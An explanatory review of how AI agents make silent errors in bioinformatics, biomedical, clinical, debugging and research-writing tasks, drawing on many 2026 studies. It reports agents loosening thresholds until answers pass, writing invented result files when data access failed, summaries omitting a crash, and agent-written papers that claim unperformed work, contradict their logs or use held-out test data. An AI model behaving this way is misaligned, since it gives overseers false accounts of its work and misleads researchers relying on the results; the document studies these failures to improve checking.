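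When a question has one right answer, disagreement between runs means that at least one of them is wrong. The cystic fibrosis task has one right answer because Fa and colleagues' data contain a known disease mutation. In other tasks, the instructions leave choices open. Analysing muscle cells, for example, requires deciding how finely to divide them into types and how strong a change in gene activity must be to count. Two careful biologists could choose differently and get different gene lists, much as Gao and Xiao's agents disagreed about trading volume.

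A low overlap can also come from the comparison method. For the four bacterial genomes, Fa and colleagues compared written descriptions of gene groups, so two runs could find the same group but count as disagreeing because they described it in different words. The zero overlap for *E. coli* is also hard to interpret, because runs that used different reference genomes could give the same mutation different coordinates, and a run that stopped early might have reported no mutations.

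Fa and colleagues compared the logs of the four transcript-counting runs to find out where variation comes from. All four used Salmon, a standard program for this task, in the same basic way. Two used similar basic settings, one kept duplicate sequences, and one turned on corrections for known sequencing biases. Fa and colleagues suggest that choices like these could explain differences in later results, but these choices made little difference here, since the counts from the four runs had a correlation of 1.00.

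Repeated runs can also agree on a wrong answer, as they did in Mehta's bug repairs. *When Stability Fails* (2026) therefore calculates one Jaccard score between the gene lists from repeated runs and another between each list and a reference list from an established statistical program. Mean overlap can mislead even as a measure of stability. *SCTA* (2026), which describes an agent system for finding genes worth testing in the laboratory, points out that the overlap can be fairly high while the top few genes, the ones a biologist would spend money on, keep changing. It also reports how many genes appear in every run. In one test, four genes appeared in all six runs.

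Repeated runs are most informative when the answers are known. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) describes 99 questions with objective answers, such as which gene a laboratory had switched off in a set of samples. Each model tried each question five times. Claude Opus 4.6 was consistent on the 76 questions that at least one human expert had solved. Of those it ever got right, it got 86% right at least four times out of five. On the 23 questions that no expert had solved, that figure fell to 44%, and it got another 44% right only once or twice. The percentages for this second set rest on a handful of questions, but they suggest that luck may play a large part in a single correct answer to a hard question.

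This variation also makes it risky to rank agents on single runs. In *BIABench* (2026), a benchmark for biological image analysis, differences between runs of the same agent on the same task accounted for six times as much of the variance in scores as the choice of agent did. If runs vary that much on BioAgent Bench, the gaps of a few points between its leading models are weak evidence that one model is better than another.

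### Where scores stand now

Later benchmarks check the results themselves, and their scores are much lower than BioAgent Bench's completion rates, even though the models are newer. BixBench3, from August 2026, gives agents the raw data and methods of 20 published studies and compares their output files with the originals. A file passes if it is close enough to the original to preserve the main biological interpretation, a threshold set with experts' help. The best of 13 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, had an average pass rate of 48%. Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 came within two points of it, whereas their predecessors had clearly trailed the closed models on BioAgent Bench.

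BixBench3 prescribes the methods because an agent that chose a valid alternative could otherwise get a low score. Its tasks are also far larger, with an average of 67 gigabytes of raw data, while Fa and colleagues limited theirs to analyses that take under four hours and fit in 48 gigabytes of memory. Larger tasks seem to be harder, since the average score across models was only 0.10 on tasks with more than 100 gigabytes of data.

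*OmicsBench* (Shaked and Nagisetty, October 2026) tested 12 models on 97 tasks, divided into 662 smaller requests. Fixed programs compare each answer with a key and accept different names for the same gene. Claude Opus 5 had the best average score, 0.57 out of 1, and the weakest model scored 0.43. Scores changed little across three runs of the same task, unlike in BIABench. The answers may still have varied, because an agent could get a different half right each time and receive the same score.

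Fa and colleagues expect agents to become more stable when users fix the tool versions, settings and reference data in advance. OmicsBench suggests that clear instructions will not fully solve the problem, because agents often replace a stated criterion with their own. For example, an agent asked to search a whole dataset might test only candidate genes it had listed itself. The most common failure was submitting more than the request called for, such as a fixed number of top genes for every group.

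Shaked and Nagisetty also told agents when an answer had failed, so the error was no longer silent, and let them try again, up to three attempts in all. This raised Opus 5's average score to 0.67, but even with all three attempts, no model brought more than 34% of its answers up to the pass mark of 0.7. That figure excludes multiple-choice requests, where agents tended to guess their way through the options. Some of the improvement on other requests may also come from guessing, since an agent that knows its gene list is wrong can loosen a threshold until the list passes, without finding the mistake in its analysis.

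## Biomedical research: faulty tool outputs and small errors carried forward

Biomedical agents query public databases for protein structures, genetic variants and clinical trials. A query can succeed even though the reply lacks something the analysis needs, so an agent can go wrong even when its input files are sound. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction*, the 2026 audit of 15 tools in ToolUniverse, examines how information gets lost between a database and an agent.

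### What gets lost between database and agent

An agent usually reaches a database through an API, an interface that accepts requests from programs and returns structured data. ToolUniverse adds a wrapper, a small program that passes the agent's request to the API and converts the reply into a form the agent can use. The agent sees only what the wrapper returns. The API may leave out a field that the database's website shows, or the wrapper may discard a field that the API supplied.

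To find such gaps, the auditors had an AI agent read each tool's manuals, release notes and bug reports and list places where the website, interface and wrapper seemed to disagree. They turned these into test questions with real identifiers and had a second agent answer them using ToolUniverse. The auditors never asked the second agent whether the data were complete, because they did not want it to diagnose the fault itself. They ran four more tests if the first showed a failure and two more if it did not.

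The automated stage covered 63 tools. Two of the auditors then checked 198 test cases from 15 tools by hand and confirmed 91 failures, 52 of them in the database interface and 25 in the wrapper. Another 11 were in the database itself or in the agent's reading of the reply, and the auditors could not determine the source of the remaining three. Missing data or fields were the most common problem.

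The auditors built every test case around a suspected fault, so the 91 failures, 46% of the cases, do not give a failure rate for ordinary use. Comparing documents also works better for finding faults in interfaces than faults in an agent's reasoning, which may partly explain why so few failures began with the agent.

In one failure, a search of the Electron Microscopy Data Bank through ToolUniverse returns at most 1,000 of the bank's more than 61,000 entries on the structures of biological molecules. If 4,000 entries match a query, the agent receives 1,000 valid records with no sign that others exist, and would report that the bank holds 1,000 such structures. Any average resolution it calculated would cover only the entries that the search happened to list first. The audit classifies this as a wrapper failure but in one place attributes it to the interface, so the split between 52 and 25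 is approximate.

Another failure affects ClinVar, which collects laboratories' reports on whether a genetic variant causes disease and gives many variants an overall classification. Only some reports count towards that classification. The website and the interface both show which ones do, but the wrapper drops this information. If one report that counts calls a variant harmful and three that do not count call it harmless, the agent would see four reports that look equally relevant and could conclude that most of the evidence points to a harmless variant.

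The auditors confirmed that information was missing and noted that the agent often failed to mention possible gaps, but they did not follow the replies into finished analyses, so they mostly did not see whether such conclusions followed. They did record a few misreadings. In one, the agent mistook a score of 500 from ChIP-Atlas, a collection of experiments on where proteins bind to DNA, for a raw count. ChIP-Atlas scores each binding site as −10 log₁₀ q, where a smaller q means that the site is less likely to be a false positive, so a score of 500 means that q is 10⁻⁵⁰. Treating the scores as counts would suggest that a site with a score of 100 has twice the support of a site with a score of 50, although its q is 100,000 times smaller.

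In another test, the agent had to find clinical trials that violated FDAAA 801, a US legal provision on reporting trial results. It searched for "FDAAA 801 violations" instead of "FDAAA 801", the correct search term for the database, and got no results. A reader who took this at face value would believe that no trial had broken the rule.

### The wrong answer about a drug's side effects

*An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake* (Mukherjee, 2026), from the trade publication BioPharma Dive on 30 September 2026, describes an error that grew as a chemistry agent worked. The agent's question was whether a molecule had a known side effect on the hepatobiliary system (the liver, gallbladder and bile ducts). This is very probably a case that *ChemToolAgent* (Yu, Baker and colleagues, 2024) sets out step by step. The agent in that paper ran on GPT-4o and had 29 tools, including one that predicts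 side effects.

The question gave the molecule in SMILES, a notation that writes a chemical structure as a line of text. The agent copied the structure into the side-effect tool but put the label "SMILES:" in front of it. The tool could not read the label as part of a molecule and returned an "Invalid SMILES" error. The agent decided that the structure was at fault and sent it, with the label still attached, to a tool that standardises SMILES. That tool also rejected it.

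The agent then gave up on the structure. It asked a general AI tool about the side effects of "a compound with both isothiazolone and sulfonamide-like structures". The tool replied with a long discussion of possible toxicity and recommended caution and liver monitoring. The agent concluded from this that the molecule was likely to have such effects and answered "Yes", but the correct answer was "No".

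Yu and colleagues classify this as an input-format error, but changing the question did more damage than the format error itself. The line of text encodes two drugs, timolol and brinzolamide, which doctors prescribe together as eye drops for glaucoma. Neither contains an isothiazolone, so the general tool's answer was about the wrong chemistry. The original error was visible because two tools had rejected the input, but it became silent when the agent switched to a tool that would accept any question.

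The error was detected because the question came from a benchmark with a recorded answer. A chemistry expert working with two doctoral students then reviewed the agent's failures and found the cause.

This kind of mistake was rare in the benchmark. Yu and colleagues attribute more than 99% of the agent's 102 errors there to tools, so at most one had another cause. Most of the errors came from wrong predictions by neural networks. Even so, the agent got 70% of the side-effect questions right, compared with 44% for GPT-4o without tools.

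Tool errors can also override what a model already knows. On an exam question about which of four elements has the lowest electron affinity, the agent began with the correct general periodic trend. It then accepted silicon from a web search, although the correct answer was calcium. In another case, one tool estimated a 7.85% chance that a drug was toxic, while a search of the chemical database PubChem found that the drug was classified as hazardous. The agent relied on PubChem, and the benchmark marked it wrong. However, the question had asked whether the drug was "classified as a hazardous substance", so the benchmark's recorded answer may be wrong.

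On general chemistry questions, the agent scored 71.0%, below the 80.5% GPT-4o scored without tools. Over 90% of the agent's errors were reasoning errors, typically a slip partway through an otherwise sensible method. One question asked what remains after a gram of rubidium reacts with a gram of bromine. The agent correctly calculated that the rubidium needed 0.00585 moles of bromine and that about 0.0063 were available. It then wrongly stated that the bromine would run out first and based its answer on that.

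### Why later steps do not correct the mistake

An agent usually treats its earlier results as facts when it plans the next step. *Masked Diffusion Language Agents for Tool-Integrated Chemical Reasoning* (2026) describes an agent that predicted the wrong product for a reaction. When later steps went badly, the agent repeated similar queries about the product's properties instead of reconsidering the product. The paper attributes this to models that write their output in sequence, and proposes a model that can revise a whole draft. The example illustrates the problem well, but it is weak evidence for the remedy because it was chosen to show the advantages of the paper's own system.

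Newer models still make these mistakes. *Crucible* (2026) found that all 14 models it tested on chemistry tasks made errors, even in simulation runs where every calculation finished within budget. Some agents ignored their own checks. For example, when Qwen3.8-Flash-Next was identifying a compound, a tool's output showed that the agent's favoured candidate had the wrong molecular formula. The agent still ranked it above a candidate with the correct formula, in first place.

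*Crucible* also includes seven design tasks that no molecule can satisfy. The agents submitted a molecule anyway in 90 of 98 attempts, sometimes after concluding that a constraint could not be met. In those cases, a researcher who received only the molecule would not know that the agent had reached this conclusion.

### Good plans and wrong code in a clinical study

An agent has more opportunities to make errors in its own code when it analyses clinical data. In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 analyse public data on 7,802 eyes with neovascular age-related macular degeneration, a disease in which abnormal blood vessels damage central vision. Moorfields Eye Hospital in London had treated the eyes with injections over about 12 years. The team used the published code and results of an earlier study of these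 data, led by Fu, as the reference.

The agent did 27 runs across three versions of Anthropic's software (Chat, Code and Cowork). In nine, it only proposed research questions. In another nine, it received three outcomes to study, wrote its own statistical plan and carried it out. In the other nine, it received a detailed plan to follow. One of those failed completely, so 17 analyses produced results.

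All nine of the agent's own plans chose suitable methods. One was the Cox model, which estimates how a factor changes the rate at which an event occurs. In the reference analysis, each additional five letters that an eye could read on a vision chart at the start raised the rate of reaching good vision by about 43%, a hazard ratio of 1.434. The code often departed from the reference or the plan:

| Error | Runs affected | Result |
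|---|---|---|
| Left out eyes at the limit of the inclusion rule | 7 of 9 with the agent's own plan | 5,794 eyes instead of 5,978 |
| Put the number of injections in the Cox model, against the supplied plan | 8 of 8 completed with that plan | Hazard ratio 12–15% too low in four runs, close to the reference in four |
| Reported the effect per letter instead of per five letters | 5 of 17 | 1.075 instead of 1.434 |
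| Divided the follow-up period into too many intervals | 1 of 17 | 83,088 rows of data instead of 35,949 |

A strict inequality, which leaves out cases that fall exactly on a limit, excluded the 184 missing eyes. The median time to reach good vision was 2.03 or 2.04 years with or without them, so this figure did not reveal the omission. The error was partly due to the agent's instructions for these runs, which did not specify how to treat the boundary. When the supplied plan did specify this, seven of the eight completed runs had the right number of eyes.

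The supplied plan included a clear instruction to leave the number of injections out of the model, with an explanation, but every completed run included it. Wu and colleagues suggest that language models reproduce a structure shown in a plan more reliably than a deliberate omission. The paper is not entirely consistent about whether the injection count should have been left out, since a note to its results table describes the count as a required variable that the agent handled incompletely.

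The effect of 1.075 per letter is calculated correctly but in an unusual unit, and it is equivalent to about 1.44 per five letters (1.075⁵). A clinician who compared 1.075 directly with published figures would still think that initial vision hardly mattered.

Better plans did not reliably lead to better code. One of the two best plans excluded the injection count, but the agent's code included it. The code for the other crashed, and the agent's summary described a corrected rerun without mentioning the crash. The least specific plan led to one of the most accurate analyses.

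In the run with too many intervals, the coding error affected the clinical conclusion. The error raised the model's concordance, a measure of how well the model ranks patients' outcomes, from 0.749 to 0.867, so the faulty model looked better than the reference. The same run reversed the direction of a hazard ratio. The agent wrote that eyes with better initial vision kept good vision for a shorter time. It called this finding paradoxical but presented it confidently instead of looking for a mistake.

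No human corrected the runs. A researcher with six years' experience in clinical data analysis read the code and compared the results with the reference, and the author of the reference analysis confirmed the findings. A clinician reviewed the written summaries and rated eight of the 17 satisfactory on every criterion. Seven of those eight came from runs that used the wrong number of eyes or included the injection count in the model. A clinician who reads only the summary could therefore approve an analysis with an error in its code.

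The reference was also flawed, because its code ignored that two eyes can belong to the same patient and several variables violated the Cox model's assumption that a factor's effect stays constant over time. The agent did not test this assumption in any of the original runs, but it ran such checks in 17 of 18 runs when Wu and colleagues later asked for them explicitly. The study covers only one model and one dataset, which people had already cleaned, so its error rates may not apply elsewhere.

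### Checks that could have stopped the errors

The database failures began before the agent had any data to analyse. If the wrapper returned the total number of matches along with the records, comparing that total with the number of records returned would expose a truncated search. This check would not reveal ClinVar's missing field, because the number of reports is correct. Finding the missing field requires comparing the wrapper's output with the interface's, and repeating the comparison when the wrapper or the interface changes. The ToolUniverse auditors recommend such tests and machine-readable notices of what each tool leaves out.

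In the drug case, the error began with a stray label in the agent's input, which the tool correctly rejected. The harness had no rule for what the agent was allowed to do next. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends that an agent retry with corrected input, switch tools when appropriate, or ask a person. Yu and colleagues' agent retried without correcting the input and switched to an unsuitable tool. Ang and colleagues distinguish what an agent can change from what it is authorized to change. Under a rule based on this distinction, an agent could remove a stray label by itself but would need approval to replace a specific molecule with a general description.

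The clinical errors began in the agent's code, so the most direct check is to compare the code with the plan. A short script could list the variables in the Cox model and flag the injection count. Repeating the analysis would have helped less with the missing eyes, because seven runs produced the same wrong number. Repetition could have exposed the injection problem, since hazard ratios from the same plan ranged from 1.22 to 1.44. Catching the reversed result took only a clinician who found it implausible and asked to see the code.

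## Debugging: agents that repair code until it runs

When a program crashes, the agent normally reads the error message, diagnoses the problem, changes the code and runs it again. It usually repeats this loop until the program finishes without reporting an error, or until it reaches a limit on time or attempts. A silent error doesn't trigger the loop because it produces no error message, and a careless repair can create a silent error by letting the program finish with wrong results.

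### What the loop fixes and what it misses

Both problems appear in one version of Necula's Eurostat test, in which the model received the error messages from a failed program and could try to repair it up to twice. All 90 programs eventually ran, but 21 of them (23.3%) gave a wrong answer. Fifteen of the 21 had run on the first attempt, so they never triggered a repair. The other six were among the 20 programs that ran only after repair.

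Necula also tested whether the error messages helped. In another version, when a program failed, the harness resent the original request without the failed program or its error message. The model got 69 of 90 answers right in both versions. The error messages in this test were brief, and 30 tasks are too few to rule out a difference of about ten percentage points either way. Still, some of the apparent success of debugging may come from simply having a second attempt.

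Diagnosis is often where debugging agents fail. *Failure as a Process*, a 2026 analysis of agents that work through a command line, found that in 24% of failed runs the agent kept repairing the wrong problem, typically for another 21 steps. Each repair was plausible, but the agent did not reconsider its diagnosis.

More rounds of repair can also make code worse. Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, made a model keep revising its repairs to 30 short programs. The share of correct programs fell from 82.0% after one revision to 67.3% after a second, although 84.7% had been correct at some point. The model was overwriting working code, so a harness should keep any version that has passed a reliable test.

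An agent can write its own tests, but these may share its misunderstanding of the task. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend the same software in stages, agents stopped when their own tests passed. In stages that followed a failure on the benchmark's hidden tests, they overlooked the earlier error 94.9% of the time. They noticed it in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those, so they had more trouble detecting errors than repairing them. Having a second agent review the code may not help much. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), which tested agents on chains of 20 software requests, found that agents asked to review code could barely distinguish correct code from incorrect code.

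Some errors cannot be fixed by changing the code. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) gave two small models coding tasks that needed data from a service that refused access. With ordinary error handling, one model wrote a result file in two of six runs and the other in three of six, and the contents must have been made up. With an extra error-handling layer, the models reported the problem in all 12 runs and never wrote a file.

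### A repair that makes the result wrong

An ordinary repair can spoil a result. In an invented example, an agent has to calculate the mean income of 1,000 survey respondents. For 900 of them, the file contains plain numbers such as 40000, and their mean income is 40,000. The other 100 live in the capital, where the survey office writes numbers with commas, such as "120,000", and their mean income is 120,000. The correct mean for the whole survey is (900 × 40,000 + 100 × 120,000) / 1,000 = 48,000.

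The program stops at the first comma with a message that it cannot convert the text to a number. The agent could respond in at least three ways:

| Repair | Rows used | Mean income |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the commas | 1,000 | 48,000 |
| Drop the rows that fail to parse | 900 | 40,000 |
| Replace unreadable values with zero | 1,000 | 36,000 |

All three repairs remove the error message and end the loop. Dropping the rows makes the result 17% too low because the people it excludes are richer than the rest. A check that compares the number of rows before and after would catch this repair but not the one that fills in zeros. A check that catches both would have to count the values the program failed to read and show where they came from.

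*AIRA* (2026), a framework for inspecting AI-written code, describes similar habits in software generally. Such code often catches every kind of error and keeps running, or switches to a fallback without reporting the switch.

### Repairing R code from social science

A test that asks only whether the code runs would accept all three repairs. Shah, Hopfgartner and Bleier (2026), in *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science*, used a stricter one. They took five published studies whose code, written in the statistical language R, reproduced the original results. They then planted faults in copies of the code to make 130 test cases in three categories:

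- Category A has faults that stop the code but leave the analysis intact, such as a wrong file path, a missing package or a typo.
- Category B requires more understanding of the code. A variable or a few lines may be missing, or a package may be out of date, often alongside faults from category A.
- Category C has gaps in the analysis itself, such as missing functions or incomplete blocks of code, and combinations of faults that can affect several files.

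Shah and colleagues based the faults on large studies of why research code fails. In one study they cite, about 74% of shared R scripts failed to run in a clean computing environment.

Shah and colleagues compared two ways of repairing the code. In the prompt-based method, a fixed program ran the script and, if it failed, sent the script and the error log to a language model. The model returned a new script, and the cycle repeated up to five times. The shortest prompt contained only the script and the log, a longer one added the text of the paper, and the fullest also included the study's other scripts and detailed instructions. In the agent-based method, an agent could open the files, edit them and rerun the analysis for up to 20 minutes. They tested two agent harnesses, OpenCode and Claude Code, and ran both on the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder. The table compares these agents with the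 prompt-based method, using the same model and the fullest prompt.

| Method | Category A | Category B | Category C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-based | 52.9% | 55.3% | 54.2% |
| OpenCode | 81.5% | 76.9% | 69.2% |
| Claude Code | 96.3% | 91.7% | 82.1% |

Other models did better with prompts alone. On category C, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 42.9% with the shortest prompt to 71.4% with the fullest. The extra material matters there because an error message can show that a function is missing but not what it should calculate, which the paper or the other scripts may explain.

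A repair counted as a success only if the script ran to the end and its output matched the original output. The agents had the original output in a folder in their computing environment. They were told not to open it until the repaired script ran, then to compare the results and record either "Reproduced" or "Not Reproduced". An agent could have looked at the original output early, or used a mismatch as a signal to keep working, as Huang's agents could. The prompt-based loop continued only after a crash, and this difference may account for some of the agents' advantage.

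The agents' success rates probably come from a different set of runs than the prompt-based results, which makes the comparison less exact than it looks. Most of the prompt-based percentages fit categories of 34, 47 and 49 cases, which add up to 130. None of the agents' six percentages matches a whole number of cases out of those totals. For example, 33 successes out of 34 would be 97.1%, not 96.3%.

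Shah and colleagues do not count repaired scripts that ran but gave wrong results as successes. They leave the analysis of these silent failures to future work, and their success rates do not show how many of the failures were silent.

### BioMaster with and without its debug agent

*BioMaster* (Su, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides a biological workflow among four agents. One plans the analysis, one writes and runs the commands, one debugs, and one checks that each step's output is complete and in the right format. To measure what debugging contributes, Su and colleagues ran each of four workflows five times with the debug agent and five times without it.

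| Workflow | With the debug agent | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Where proteins bind to DNA | All stages completed in every run | Failed at the step that locates the binding sites |
| Mutations acquired during life | Variant calling succeeded in 80% of runs | Alignment succeeded in 40% of runs, variant calling in none |
| How DNA folds inside the cell | Steps succeeded in 60–80% of runs | Nearly all steps failed |
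| Differences in gene activity | Every run completed | Every run failed before measuring gene activity |

A step counted as successful if it ran, whether or not its result was correct. The 80% for variant calling, the step that lists the mutations, is four runs out of five, which is too few for a precise estimate. In another test in the same paper, BioMaster completed every stage of a DNA-folding workflow in all five runs. Unlike Necula's comparison, this one cannot separate the benefit of a diagnosis from the benefit of another attempt, because it lacks a version that simply tries again after a failure.

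The debug agent responds to error codes, recognisable error messages in the logs, and missing or empty output files. It does not look for malformed biological data or unexpected values. In one analysis, a script expected Entrez gene IDs but received a mixture of gene names and identifiers from both mice and humans. Many such mismatches would stop a program, but this workflow completed every step and produced a compromised result.

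Some evidence suggests that BioMaster's results can be sound. Su and colleagues reanalysed the data from four kinds of task by hand and got similar results. BioMaster's maps of DNA folding, for example, correlated with the manual ones at above 0.99. In a separate test, five people without training in bioinformatics used the system to find genes whose activity differed between groups of cells, and about 85% of the top genes matched an expert's list. The differences came mainly from parameter choices, such as how strictly to filter the data, which a debug agent has no reason to check.

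### Code that runs on only one computer

Even a successful run may depend on software that happens to be on the agent's computer. To run the program elsewhere, another researcher has to install its dependencies, which are the packages of existing code it needs. Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, gave 100 programming tasks to each of three agents: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini. The prompts asked for complete code, a list of all dependencies with their versions, and instructions. They then tried to run each of the 300 projects on a clean machine with only the packages the agent had listed.

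Of the 300 projects, 205 (68.3%) ran as delivered. The rate was 89.2% for Python, 61.9% for JavaScript and 44.0% for Java, whose configuration files are more complicated. Bugs in the code, such as wrong file locations or variables with no starting value, caused 50 of the 95 failures. Missing dependencies, the paper's focus, caused only 10. Another 16 projects were too malformed to process. Most of these failures produce visible errors, so an agent that tested its project on a clean machine before delivering it could find many of them.

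The paper's figures for hidden dependencies are inconsistent. According to the text, 13% of projects have an undeclared package, but the tables list 13 projects, or 4.3%. The text also states that a Python project declaring three packages typically loads 37, about 12 times as many, while a chart shows only 2.5 times as many for Python.

Most of these additional packages are dependencies of the declared ones, and the installation program fetches them automatically. In one machine-learning project, the agent listed three packages and forgot a fourth, NumPy, while the running program loaded 52. The code can run without a complete list, but if nobody records the exact versions, a later installation may fetch a newer package with different default settings, and the same code may produce different numbers without an error. Vangala and colleagues recommend publishing a lock file, which fixes the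 version of every package, including indirect dependencies.

### Searching for methodological bugs

Some tools search for silent errors directly by checking code for known mistakes. A linter examines code without running it, usually for bad style or common programming errors. *scicode-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) presents a linter that checks for 66 patterns of poor scientific practice.

One pattern is data leakage. Researchers estimate how well a machine-learning model will work on new cases by testing it on data not used in training. Before training, a program often rescales the data by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. If it calculates these from the training and test data together, information about the test data leaks into training, and the model may look better than it is. Correct code calculates both from the training data alone. Another pattern is a missing random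 seed. Samsonau's tool found a published speech program that lets users choose a seed but ignores it, so two runs with the same seed can split the data differently.

Large language models (Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6) wrote a yes-or-no question for each pattern, along with examples of faulty and correct code. A much smaller model, which can run on a researcher's own workstation, then answers the 66 questions for each file. On the short examples written for the patterns, it was right 97.7% of the time. It did less well on other code:

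| Code tested | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 50 AI-written scripts with 148 planted bugs | 58% | 85% |
| Notebooks labelled by people: leakage when preparing data | 65% | 100% |
| Notebooks labelled by people: repeated use of test data | 80% | 18% |
| Published code from 35 papers kept out of development | 54% | Not measured |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether each of the 74 warnings about the published code was right. It confirmed 40, rejected 28 and was unsure about six, which leaves nearly half unconfirmed. The tool's actual false-positive rate on this code is unknown.

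The tool's critical warnings were its least reliable. In an earlier set of 38 papers, which Samsonau used to improve the questions, Sonnet confirmed only five of 21 critical warnings, which include warnings about data leakage. Less serious warnings had a precision of about 70%, but some of them concern problems that don't make a result wrong, such as slow code or code that would crash on a computer without a graphics processor. The tool also reads one file at a time, so it can miss a mistake that spans several.

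### Comparing a faulty system with a sound one

Correct analysis code can still give wrong results if the software beneath it is faulty. Researchers often run open-weight models on serving software such as vLLM or SGLang, which makes the models faster. *EKKA* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault in vLLM that lowered the accuracy of Google's model Gemma 3 by nearly 30% on a standard test and produced no warning. Asked for the total cost of a food order, the model answered $29 under a slower reference program and $100 under vLLM. Developers spent months on wrong diagnoses before they found that vLLM was making every layer of the model use only nearby words, a restriction meant for only some layers.

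EKKA looks for such causes by running the same prompts through the faulty software and a trusted reference version. A language model is a long series of components, each of which passes numbers to the next. An agent matches the components in the two versions, which may have different names and structures, and writes code to put their outputs into the same format. EKKA then calculates an error ratio for each component:

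error ratio = ‖T − E‖ / ‖R − E‖

T is the output of the software under investigation, R is the output of the reference version, and E is the reference output calculated with more exact arithmetic. The double bars denote the overall size of a difference. Both versions normally round their numbers to save time, so small differences are expected. If T contains only ordinary rounding error, the ratio is close to 1. In the Gemma 3 case, it was 17 at the faulty component. The error also affects later components, so EKKA looks for the first point where the ratio rises above 1.5 and stays high.

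Gu and colleagues tested EKKA on 17 real silent errors in vLLM and SGLang. In each run it named three suspects, and the true cause was among them 80% of the time. Over five runs per error, it found the cause at least once for 88% of the errors. On nine of the errors, two general coding agents with the same underlying model found the cause in 60% and 48% of runs, compared with 84% for EKKA. A diagnosis cost about $30. EKKA also diagnosed four open errors, which the developers confirmed, though one of them is also among the 17.

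The error ratio clearly separated sound components from faulty ones. In working models, 99% of components had ratios below 1.41, while the faulty components in the nine errors had ratios from 3.13 to about 1,094. Every test case contained a known fault, so these figures don't give a false-positive rate for whole diagnoses. Even a successful diagnosis normally includes two wrong suspects that a developer has to rule out.

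EKKA needs a working reference version, which an original analysis rarely has. It also starts from a bug report, so someone must already have noticed that the model's answers had become worse.

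## Following a research protocol: 135 papers written by agents

Working code can still carry out the wrong study. Wu and colleagues' agent, for example, put a variable into its model that the supplied plan had excluded. That plan covered one analysis of one dataset. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents followed a protocol across whole research projects. Nine agents each had to run experiments and write a paper for each of 15 research directions set by scientists. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed a check of whether they accurately described the work behind them.

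### The task specification

Lee and colleagues recruited ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of the US Department of Energy's national laboratories. Each proposed follow-ups to their own papers that, as far as they knew, nobody had published. The topics include quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science, and all the experiments run on computers. For some follow-ups, the goal is a better score on a known measure. About half are more exploratory, such as finding out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. For those, the agent also has to decide which experiment would answer the question.

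The agent received the original paper, its code and data, and a task specification, which served as the protocol. The specification described the research direction, what had to stay fixed, what the agent could design for itself, which results counted as success, and which files the agent had to submit. It also set rules of conduct, such as requiring the agent to make every number in its own paper traceable to a log entry. The specification included every condition checked in grading, so no agent failed because of a hidden rule.

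One direction concerns SNAP, a method for simulating metals. SNAP describes each atom's surroundings with a list of numbers and calculates the atom's energy from it. Experts designed the list by hand, and the agent had to replace it with one learned from data while keeping the form of the energy calculation. To measure how much data the new method needs, the agent had to train it on 5%, 10%, and so on up to 95% of the data, with ten random draws at each size, for a total of 190 fits for a single curve. An agent could save time by making three draws instead of ten, and the curve might look much the same.

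Claude Opus 5 drafted the specifications and the grading questions, and the scientists then made 112 edits. Some edits made vague targets precise, such as changing improvement on a "vast majority" of five test functions to improvement on at least four. Others corrected facts. For one research direction, the draft stated that a signal inside a neural network had tracked the network's errors in the original paper, but the scientist pointed out that this held only when training had penalised the signal. Any such mistake that the scientists missed would have reached all nine agents.

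The agents had internet access and no time limit, and for six of the directions they had eight powerful graphics processors. When an agent ended its session, the harness restarted it up to five times to review its own work, unless the agent judged the paper complete. The runs took 1,943 hours, or about 14 hours per paper.

### Integrity, completeness and sufficiency

Lee and colleagues graded each paper on three conditions:

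- Integrity: the paper gives a true account of the work. Its numbers match the logs, and the method it describes matches the code.
- Completeness: the agent has handed in all the required material.
- Sufficiency: the work meets the scientist's standard for a successful follow-up.

Each condition consists of a list of questions, or items, specific to the direction. The score for a condition is

p = items passed / items on the list

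Strict grading requires p = 1, while lenient grading requires p ≥ 0.9. A paper is valid only if it meets all three conditions under strict grading.

The judge was also an agent, GPT-6 Astra running in OpenAI's Codex harness. It graded every submission four times, and an item passed if it received the highest possible rating in at least three of the four gradings.

A paper with invented numbers can fail the integrity check, but so can one with a table from an outdated version of the code, so a failure does not prove an intention to deceive. The condition is still fair, because even an agent whose experiments go badly can satisfy it by reporting what it did.

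### What the agents delivered

In the table, the last column combines the items for completeness and sufficiency. Each agent wrote 15 papers.

| Model | Integrity items passed | Papers passing integrity (strict) | Papers passing integrity (lenient) | Other items passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 11 | 13 | 83.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 4 | 9 | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 6 | 9 | 74.9% |
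| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 0 | 0 | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 0 | 0 | 60.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.7% | 0 | 0 | 51.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 0 | 0 | 66.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 0 | 0 | 52.9% |
| GLM 5.3 | 54.4% | 0 | 0 | 44.3% |

Scientific quality and integrity did not always go together. Claude Opus 5 did better than the older Opus 4.8 on the scientists' requirements but worse on integrity. Only 12 of the 135 papers passed at least 90% of the sufficiency items. Claude Fable 5 wrote two of them, but none of its papers passed 90% of the integrity items.

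Lee and colleagues sorted the integrity failures into seven overlapping categories:

| Fault | Papers |
|---|---|
| The paper and the code differ | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the recorded evidence | 85 |
| The paper claims work that the agent did not do | 68 |
| The agent used held-out test data during development | 23 |
| Comparisons or conclusions are misleading | 21 |
| The paper misreports the results of the method it compares itself with | 15 |
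| Results typed into the code appear as computed ones | 2 |

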